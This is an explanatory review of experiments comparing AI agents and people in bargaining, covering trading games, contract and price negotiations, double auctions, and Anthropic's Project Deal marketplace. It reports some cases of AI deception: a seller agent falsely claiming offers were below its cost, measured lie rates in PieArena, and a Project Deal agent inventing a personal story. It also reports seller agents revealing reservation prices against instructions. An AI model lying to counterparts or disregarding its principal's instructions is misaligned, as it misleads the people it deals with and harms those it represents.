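An agent that gives money away hurts its principal but doesn't necessarily reduce the total surplus, because the money goes to the other side. AI agents could therefore match people on the total and do worse on the split, or the reverse. They could also bargain very differently from people and get the same results. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people and agents take part in the same negotiation.

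### Trading chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They recruited 216 people online to play in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour, and the game had versions with two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns to propose swaps, such as six red chips for eight green ones, and had no other way to communicate. If both other players accepted, the swap went to one of them at random. The game ended after nine proposals, and players could earn the increase in the value of their chips as real money.

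Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player sells ten blue chips for ten green ones, the seller gains $5 − $2 = $3 and the buyer gains $9 − $5 = $4. A different number of green chips would only divide the same $7 differently, so the total gain depends on whether the chips reach the players who value them most.

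Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that trading could have produced in each game. If v is a player's value for one chip of a given colour, and a is the number of those chips the player holds at the end, the calculation finds the holdings that

maximise the sum of v × a over all players and colours,

on the condition that the group keeps the same number of chips of each colour and nobody ends up worse off than at the start. This upper limit assumes that someone knows every player's values. No player did, and private information generally keeps self-interested traders from realising every gain, so even skilled players should fall short of it.

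The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of three identical AI agents. Some groups were language models, and others were Bayesian agents, programs the researchers wrote for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have. When another player accepts or refuses a swap, it rules out the values that don't fit that response. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, based on how much it would gain and how likely somebody is to accept. It accepts any swap that benefits it at all, so it has no norm of fairness.

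The table shows how much of the largest possible gain each kind of group captured. The last two columns describe accepted swaps in the three-colour game.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Chips given per chip received | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | 1.0 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | 1.8 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | 1.4 | $0.33 |
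| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | 0.9 | $3.17 |

The differences in total gain between people and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. With three or four colours, Gemini did clearly worse than people, and the Bayesian agents clearly better.

People and GPT-4o differed mainly in style. People typically swapped equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away almost two chips for each one it received, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these trades. The concessions didn't leave a group of GPT-4o agents worse off overall, because one copy's concession was another's gain. But a principal could lose a lot if the other side took its agent's concessions and offered none in return. Qian and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't measure it, because they never mixed people and agents in one group.

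It isn't clear that GPT-4o was being generous or that people were being fair. The instructions told the language models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a swap at a loss. Both models sometimes proposed losing swaps anyway, and in the two-colour game Gemini lost an average of about $0.31 on its own accepted proposals. These proposals look more like errors than attempts to be generous. People who offered equal numbers of chips may simply have been following an easy rule. Such swaps are not necessarily equal in value, and nobody could see what the chips were worth to the others. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, also offered exactly one chip for one chip about 90% of the time. Some people said afterwards that they had tried to be fair, but twice as many responses mentioned maximising profit as mentioned collaboration.

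The Bayesian agents are more relevant to the question of norms, because they were selfish and produced the largest total. They asked for more than people did, and the other players often refused, but a refusal used up only one turn and revealed something about those players' values. No agent turned down a profitable swap for being lopsided.

However, the Bayesian agents assumed everyone would accept any gain, which was true in their own groups. The same demands might have failed badly with people. Qian and colleagues also had to design the program around this one game, and doubt it would do well in real negotiations that depend on trust. The two language models in the table are versions from May 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

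### Contracts with several terms

Newer models vary in whether they reach better or worse deals than people. *PieArena* compared 13 of them with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. A recruiter and a candidate negotiated a job offer's salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. They disagreed about some terms and wanted the same thing on others, and neither could see how the other scored the options. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated, and each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself.

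They also ran every model with a planning aid that made the model track what the other side seemed to want and set a goal for each round. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gain for some of the models.

| Pair | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
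| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the planning aid, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 reached deals with clearly more total value than the students did, six models reached deals with clearly less, and four showed no clear difference. With the aid, five models beat the students and none did clearly worse. The aid closed most of the gap, which suggests that the weaker models had mainly failed to work out which terms to trade.

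These averages leave out negotiations without a verified deal. GPT-5 reached a verified deal in 19 of its 20 negotiations and Grok 4 in 18. If the missing deals counted as zero, GPT-5 would score about 91% and Grok 4 about 85%, so Grok 4's lead over the students would disappear. Some of these negotiations may have ended in agreement, though, since several models had trouble recording their deals in the required format.

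A more recent experiment had much bleaker results. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents from two unnamed model families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts. Each contract covered five issues with five options each, and the researchers calculated what each of the 3,125 possible contracts was worth to both sides. The two sides could both gain by trading concessions on two of the issues, because each cared more about a different one. Their interests were directly opposed on a third issue, and a fourth mattered little to either side. On the fifth, both wanted the same option, as when an employer and a candidate prefer the same office.

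The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, after an average of about six turns. But only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to choose the setting that both of them wanted.

For comparison, Li and colleagues asked what would happen if someone picked a contract at random from those both sides would accept.

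| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared interest satisfied | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents' deals lost slightly less value than the random contracts did. On the other two measures, the researchers could not distinguish the agents' results from chance. The comparison also shows that 0.7% is less dramatic than it sounds, because very few of the acceptable contracts are efficient and a deal that narrowly misses counts as a failure. Missing the shared interest is harder to excuse, because an agent only had to notice it.

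Dishonesty doesn't seem to be the main cause. Li and colleagues told some agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to mislead. The honest pairs lost 19.5% of the joint value and the others lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So a norm of honesty is not enough if the agents don't use what they learn.

Li and colleagues also tested how well a model could infer what the partner wanted from the transcript after each negotiation. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and recognised the shared interest 36.9% of the time. The model also tended to attribute its own assigned priorities to the partner. It identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the partner's, but only 51.6% of the time when it was given different priorities and the same transcript. All these answers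 came from one model, so others may be less prone to this error.

Li and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show that agents do worse than people. People make the same kind of mistake. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which two people had compatible interests. They found that people often settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another readily available one. This "lose-lose effect", as they called it, sometimes occurs even when people realise that their interests are compatible.

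*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) proposed that people reach poor compromises mainly because they misjudge what the other side wants. People tend to assume a conflict where there is none. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the other party wants a different office may offer to meet halfway when both could have had the office they wanted.

The agents in *Mind or Message?* therefore share a well-known human weakness, but it is unclear whether theirs is worse. Their loss of 20.5% can't be fairly compared with the 12.6% that the students in *PieArena* left unclaimed, because the two studies used different negotiations and scoring, and the students had just taken a course in negotiation. Within *PieArena*, where the comparison is fair, the best models were better than those students at finding joint gains.

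### Who gets the larger share

In *Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), language-model agents played suppliers and retailers negotiating a wholesale price and an order quantity. Compared with people in an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman, the agents were more inclined to reach agreement, which made the supply chain more efficient but potentially made the division of profits more unequal.

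In a later summary, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a short-sighted belief that any agreement is better than none. They suggest the belief may come from training on human feedback, which rewards cooperative answers. It raises total profit when every possible deal is profitable, but it also makes an agent easy to push towards bad terms. When suppliers' costs rose, their margins shrank more with AI agents than with people because the agents tended to accept less profitable deals.

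Kirshner and colleagues also tested deception. Leading the agents to believe that the supplier's costs were higher than they were could raise the supplier's profit but reduce the retailer's profit and their combined profit. Agents that are willing to agree can therefore still reach inefficient deals when they have been misled about how much there is to share.

When price is the only issue, completed deals can differ only in how the two sides split the gain. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. They took human results from an earlier experiment and ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides. The table shows median prices when the parties could talk freely.

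| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the $10,000 surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

People settled halfway between the two reservation values, a midpoint neither side could see directly. The models' deals favoured the buyer, and in two cases the typical deal left the seller with no surplus. Buyer agents opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Seller agents often revealed their reservation price early, despite instructions not to. When people bargain, one person's disclosure tends to prompt the other's, but a seller that reveals its limit to a buyer that doesn't reciprocate loses the surplus.

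Shah and colleagues describe the models as rigid, but their own measure only partly supports this. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c),

where y is the offer and x is the round. The other letters are constants that set the curve's shape and position. The larger a is, the faster the offers change, and the fastest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. For a negotiation of T rounds, the rigidity index is

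1 − 1.32/(|a| × T).

The index is close to 1 if a party makes its concessions in one short burst and barely moves otherwise, and close to 0 if it concedes steadily. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.74 as sellers but only between 0.01 and 0.39 as buyers, so the model buyers were less rigid than people. However, the index isn't very informative about the model buyers, because a buyer that opens at $225,000 and gets that price has made hardly any concessions.

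The models also often didn't adjust to changes in bargaining power. The researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in a strong position. The description of the house and its neighbourhood affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than bargaining power did. Its median prices ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 across six scenarios with the description, and were $225,000 in all six without it, even though neither side's reservation value had changed. Shah and colleagues had no human results for these scenarios, so they can't say how much better people would have adapted.

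Some differences in tactics may not affect the outcome much. People listened and asked probing questions 30% of the time, more than they used any other approach, while the models did so less than 5% of the time. People and models both rarely invented a better offer from someone else, with rates of 3% for people and 7% for o4-mini. In *PieArena*, language-model judges found that models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. But lying was only weakly linked to success. When different models negotiated with each other, always lying was associated with only about three percentage points more of the surplus than never lying.

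The split also depends heavily on the set-up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that changing which company's model acted as the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Instructions about how patient an agent should be had an even larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation the researchers could explain. An uneven split in one experiment may therefore reflect the choice of model and instructions more than anything AI agents have in common.

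### People bargaining with AI agents

In most of these experiments, people and agents did not negotiate with each other. Mixed pairs show whether an agent that does well with copies of itself can also do well against a person, and whether people treat it as they would treat another person.

In *PieArena*, students with training in negotiation bargained with GPT-5 over the sale of a small property, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The students were always the sellers, and the researchers didn't run this case with two people, so part of the gap could come from the role. But GPT-5 didn't show the weakness that Qian and colleagues feared in GPT-4o.

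The students did better in a second exercise, a job offer negotiation in which the researchers assigned roles at random. They took 53.8% of the joint gain, though that lead could be due to chance. They had just been coached on trading concessions across several issues, while GPT-5 had the planning aid. Both results concern how the two sides split the joint gain, and neither suggests that a strong model concedes too readily to people.

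Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, review similar evidence from Chen and Huang, who studied supply-chain negotiations between human retailers and AI suppliers. Most outcomes resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the parties could exchange only structured offers.

Fu and colleagues ran their own experiment with 78 people at the University of Osaka. Two players negotiated how to divide 100 points. Player 1 made the first offer, Player 2 could answer with a counteroffer, and Player 1 could then make a final one. Each delay multiplied Player 1's payoff by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

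Two selfish players would reason backwards from the last stage, where Player 1 could keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. To match that, Player 2 would have to offer 60 points in the second stage, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. Player 2 would keep the other 40, worth 16 after the delay. So Player 1 could open by offering 16 and expect Player 2 to accept.

People's opening offers were far higher than this, averaging 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split 27 times out of 130 to another person, but only nine times to GPT-5.4. People seem to apply their norms of fairness to AI agents, but less strongly.

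In a further version, GPT-5.4's earnings could affect what another participant was paid. The table shows how the negotiations ended.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, with earnings that could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deal | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Deal after a delay | 3.1% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| No deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Points lost overall | 10–11% | 8–10% | 4–6% |

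The last row follows from the points lost to delay. A deal in the second stage wastes 40% to 60% of the points, depending on the split, and one in the third stage wastes 64% to 84%. Negotiations with an AI agent broke down less often than those between people, but more of their deals came after a delay, so they lost nearly as many points. With only 26 people in each version, the remaining difference in total value between the first two columns is too small to rely on.

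In Fu and colleagues' study, people accepted opening offers below 50 about equally often from a person (85.3%) and from GPT-5.4 (86.0%). An earlier study they cite, by Borthakur and others, found that people were more likely to refuse a disadvantageous offer if it came from an AI. When GPT-5.4's earnings could go to another participant, acceptance rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues interpret this as concern for that person. But they had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted to benefit themselves.

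GPT-5.4 didn't behave like a selfish bargainer either. It opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, although a selfish partner should have accepted 16. It also refused about 18% of the offers below 50 that people made to it. In the version where its earnings went to nobody, its counteroffers gave the other player about 58 points on average. That left it with 42, which the delay reduced to about 17. In all 20 of those refusals, its counteroffer was worth less to it than the offer it had just refused. When people do this, economists usually infer that they dislike unfair treatment. GPT-5.4 may have learned the same norm, or it may have failed to account for the cost of delay.

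## Does it help AI agents to know what the other side can accept?

The agents that Li and colleagues tested often misjudged what their partners wanted and left about a fifth of the joint value unclaimed. Telling agents more about each other can help them find a better deal, but it can also encourage each of them to demand a larger share. For example, a seller that learns that a buyer would pay up to 100 also learns how much it can ask for.

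*Who Should Know What?* varied only what the agents knew. Ten models negotiated with copies of themselves in three settings, under instructions to maximise their own gains. In the trading game, two agents swapped units of two resources. In price bargaining, a buyer and a seller took turns naming a price for one item. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. Every agent knew its own values or cost, and the table shows what else it knew.

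| Information | Trading game | Price bargaining | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Nothing about the other's values | Only the range that values and costs came from | Nothing about the others' values or costs |
| Coarse | Which resource the other prefers | That some price would benefit both | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs |
| Full | The other's exact values | The other's exact value or cost | Everyone's exact values and costs |

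For trades and auctions, the researchers measured the share of the possible gains that the agents realised. In price bargaining every deal realises the whole surplus, so they scored how evenly the deal divided it:

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. This matches the score that Liu and colleagues used, so an even split scores 1 and a split of 50 to 10 scores about 0.56. No deal scores 0.

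The next table shows how some models' results changed between coarse and full information. Some entries give only the direction of the change.

| Model | Trading game | Price bargaining (six messages) | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | Fell |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |
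| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% to 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% to 92.0% |

Full information lowered the auction results of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the other two settings, it helped some models and hurt others. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with higher effort. The margins of error reflect differences between markets but not how much a model's behaviour would vary in repeated runs of the same market.

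### Auctions in which nobody trades

The auction ranks bids from highest to lowest and asking prices from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order. A pair trades at the midpoint between the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price, and nobody can revise a price.

Suppose two buyers each value an item at 100 and two sellers each have a cost of 40, so two trades would create a surplus of 120. Agents that know only their own value or cost might be cautious, with the buyers bidding 80 and the sellers asking 60, and both pairs would then trade at 70. With full information, the buyers bid 45 because they know the sellers could accept anything above 40, and the sellers ask 95 because they know the buyers could pay up to 100. No bid reaches an asking price, so all four get nothing.

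Something like this happened in the experiment. With full information, sellers running on every model set higher markups over their costs, and buyers running on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. They lost so much because buyers in some of those pairs bid less than the sellers asked.

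Full information did the most harm in markets where there was most to gain from trading. When the least valuable worthwhile trade was worth between 35 and 50, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full information. When it was worth only 2 to 8, several models completed more, probably because they could see exactly how little room they had to bargain.

The researchers also ran auctions in which one model controlled the buyers and another the sellers. They tested all six pairings of four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5), and every pairing did worse with full information, by 5 to 15 percentage points. So the problem also occurs between different models.

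### People and random bidders in auctions

Double auctions are usually very efficient when people trade in them. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, began a long series of experiments in which people who knew only their own values or costs soon traded at prices close to where supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that named random prices. The programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade as long as they could not trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' intelligence.

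The random traders in those auctions could keep naming new prices, while the language models had a single sealed round, in which random traders would also have done badly. Suppose a buyer with a value of 100 bids a random amount between 0 and 100, and a seller with a cost of 40 asks for a random amount between 40 and 100. The bid reaches the asking price only 30% of the time, but if they can try ten times, they trade 97% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 is worse at trading than a random number generator. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the random traders' result and shows that it also depends on a detail of the auction rules that earlier researchers had overlooked.

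*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) provides a closer comparison, because most of its participants knew everyone's values and costs. Four buyers and four sellers called out prices over five trading periods. Each unit was worth $17.70 to any buyer and cost any seller $15.40. In one version of the market, people realised 99% of the possible gains, and in three others about 90%. When the researchers repeated one of the 90% versions with values and costs kept private, people realised 90% of the possible gains, compared with 91% when everyone knew them.

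Full information therefore didn't damage this market the way it damaged the models' auctions. It may have changed how the gains were divided. Sellers got about 55% of the gain from each unit when everyone knew the numbers and about 17% when they didn't, but there were only a few sessions of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. In four of Smith's earlier sessions with full information, however, prices no longer settled reliably. Smith attributed this to sellers seeing how little they would earn at the competitive price and holding out for more.

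Even this comparison is loose, because a person whose price nobody accepts can improve it a moment later and learn from one period to the next. Nobody has shown that people would avoid the collapse in a single sealed round.

### More deals, but less even ones

Grok 4.7's bargaining score fell from 0.71 with coarse information to 0.17 with full information, but this drop reflects a different problem from its similarly poor auction result. With coarse information, Grok's agents reached a deal in 80% of negotiations, and those deals scored 0.89 on average. With full information, they reached a deal every time and so wasted none of the surplus, but the deals scored only 0.17 because they divided it very unevenly.

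The agent that spoke first usually got most of the surplus. Grok's sellers received 98.7% of it when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. The rules favoured the opener because the agent sending the sixth and last message could only accept or reject. This let the opener make the final offer, like the proposer in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 seems to have used this advantage. With full information, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 57% of negotiations, compared with 17% with coarse information. In about three-quarters of those last offers, it demanded more than it had before.

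When the researchers allowed only two messages, one agent made an offer and the other accepted or refused it. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, had 374 people play almost the same game, with the buyer making a single offer. The buyer's value was 70 or 90 and the seller's cost was 10 or 30, so everyone knew that a deal was possible, as the agents did with coarse information. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

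| Players | Exact values unknown | Exact values known to both |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 0.4% |

With full information, people split the gains more evenly, while GPT-5.1 agents split them less evenly. Huang and colleagues found that when sellers couldn't see a buyer's value, human buyers with a high value made lower offers to pass for low-value buyers, and sellers tended to believe them. Full information made this bluff impossible. GPT-5.1 buyers used the information to offer almost nothing, and GPT-5.1 sellers accepted.

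The instructions probably explain part of this difference. The bargaining agents were told that there was no additional reward for "agreement, equality, fairness, or the other agent's payoff". People in the human experiment earned money for themselves, but nobody told them to disregard fairness. Language models don't always behave this way. For example, GPT-5.4 offered people 40 points out of 100 in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

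Other models were nearly as selfish in the two-message game but not in longer ones. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's two-message deals scored 0.06 on average, or a split of about 98.5 to 1.5. Its six-message deals scored 0.83, or roughly 70 to 30. If both agents had been perfectly selfish, the opener would have received almost everything in both cases. GPT-6 Sol may have had some regard for fairness when it had more messages in which to argue, or it may have failed to reason backwards from the last message.

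### Why information makes people split more evenly

Since some of the earliest bargaining experiments, people have moved towards equal payoffs when they knew what both sides stood to gain. Roth and Malouf (1982) describe their 1979 experiment in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. Pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of a prize. In one game the prize was $1.25 for one person and $3.75 for the other. Pairs who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average, most of the 50-ticket gap that would have made their expected winnings equal.

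Two later experiments help explain why. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews one with chips as prizes. People who learned how many chips the other person could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. They seem to have cared about equality in money rather than in any number they were shown.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) varied who knew the prizes. The outcome depended most on whether the person with the smaller prize knew both prizes. That person would gain from equal winnings, but can argue for them only if they know the prizes are unequal.

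Information mainly helped the AI agent that made the last offer. In the two-message game, telling only the seller the exact numbers raised the seller's gain for all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, it left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

### When there is little to share

Full information helped agents most when the surplus was small. When the surplus was 15 or less, all six pairings of different models scored 0.08 to 0.78 higher with full information. When the surplus was above 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 0.13 to 0.28 lower with full information.

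In one negotiation where the agents had the least information, they lost a small surplus because the seller bluffed about its cost. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6. The buyer raised its offer to 26, but the seller again claimed that this was below its cost and ended the talks, giving up a profit of 3.6. A buyer that knew the seller's cost would have known that both claims were false.

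Exact numbers also prevented some plain errors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money in 13 of its 180 negotiations with the least information or coarse information, but in none of its 90 with full information.

People show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had buyers and sellers negotiate over three items at once. More information led to more agreements when the surplus was small, but could lead to fewer when it was large, because people took greater risks by holding out and disagreed about whether an even split was right. Information can therefore make people fight over how to divide the surplus, partly because of their ideas of fairness.

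### Enough information to find the deal

In the trading game, an agent can use exact values to work out how little it has to give. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 20 and each Y at 80, and B's values are the reverse. If A trades its two X for B's two Y, each gains 120. If A offers only one X for the two Y, A gains 140 and B gains 40. B should still accept, but their combined gain falls from 240 to 180. If A knew only that B preferred X, it couldn't be sure that B would agree to such a lopsided swap.

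Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made exactly these swaps in one market, two for two with coarse information and one for two with full information. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers of this kind when it had exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more room to make them, they rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

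Full information still raised Claude Sonnet 5's results overall, because the model often missed the best trade without it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already realised more than 97% of the possible gains with coarse information, so they had little room to improve. Good trades were much harder to find with ten resources than with two. In the ten-resource game, full information helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. It raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains from 64% to 80%, although it had lowered that model's results in the two-resource game.

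Sometimes a negotiator needs to know only the total surplus, not the other side's cost for each item. Suppose a buyer values each of three items at 50, and they cost the seller 40, 90 and 40. Trading the first and third items gives the largest surplus, 20. A buyer who knows this total but not the costs can ask for half of it by offering 10 less than its own value for any combination: 40 for one item, 90 for two or 140 for all three. The seller does best by selling the first and third items for 90, and gains 10. In the experiment by Bochet and colleagues, people who knew only the total surplus did almost as well as people who knew everything, provided they could make offers on combinations. Knowing the total hardly helped people who had to negotiate each item separately.

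Another way to use exact values is to give them to a mediator. *Who Should Know What?* tested this with four models in 30 trading markets. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed a swap, and the two agents each privately accepted or rejected it. With exact values, the mediator's proposals led to almost the largest possible gains. But with coarse information or the least information, direct negotiation beat mediation, since the agents could learn about each other by talking. Agents negotiating directly also did better with coarse information than with full information.

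The mediator's goal and procedure differed from the negotiators', so its success doesn't come only from who held the information. The researchers also gave it the agents' true values. A real mediator would usually have to ask for them, and agents that care only about their own gains may have reason to lie.

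## What happens when AI agents buy, sell and contract for people?

In most laboratory tests, researchers tell each agent exactly what a deal is worth to its principal. But someone who sends an agent to sell a bicycle has to explain in words what they want for it, and the agent has to infer anything they leave out. Trials with real people and real goods therefore test both how well an agent understands its principal and how well it bargains.

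### A marketplace without human hagglers

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let AI agents trade the employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees again.

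They did this in four markets with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

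The agents used some familiar human conventions. One asked $75 for a folding bike in need of repair, another offered $55, and the buyer accepted the seller's proposal to split the difference at $65. This convention settles a price quickly, but it favors whoever makes the more extreme opening offer. If the seller had asked $95, the midpoint would have been $75. In a mixed market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Some of the agents' habits were unhelpful. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent made up a story about moving into a new home.

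The table compares Opus with Haiku. The estimates adjust for differences between people or between items, so they don't simply reflect who had better things to sell. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
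| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so these differences are large. By these estimates, an item would cost about $5 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if the roles were reversed. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

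People hardly noticed whether Opus or Haiku had bargained for them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant that the deal strongly favoured one side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. That sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and an average near 4 could include deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. A real customer would see only one, and would have even less chance of noticing a weak agent.

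Only the weaker side lost from the price differences. The extra deals are harder to classify. They may have created new surplus, or Opus agents may have reached the best items before Haiku agents.

A transfer can still cause a joint loss if people pay to benefit from it. If both parties switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel, raising the price by only about $0.23. Suppose the better model cost an extra $1 per deal. Each party would gain about $1.50 by upgrading alone, but if both upgraded, they would spend $2 between them and trade at almost the same price as before. The pair would benefit from upgrading only if the better models also found deals that the weaker ones missed.

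### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who wanted hard bargaining didn't pay less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

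Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), found that the outcomes AI agents negotiate depend heavily on the identity and characteristics of the people who write their instructions. They compared people negotiating with each other with AI agents following instructions that people had written. Outcomes varied at least as much among the agents as among the people, and perhaps more, even though the agents shared the same underlying software. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Agentic interactions* (2025), people differ considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they want. The researchers warn that this could become a new source of inequality.

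Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two results. One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which may have evened out differences in how well people explain themselves, while people in the other experiment wrote the instructions themselves.

More variation in prices doesn't necessarily mean less surplus. If a good costs its seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer, three sales at 65, 70 and 75 create a total surplus of 180, and so do three sales at 45, 70 and 95. The second set divides that surplus much less equally, and a person who always got the smaller share would have good reason to complain.

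### Trading well with the wrong information

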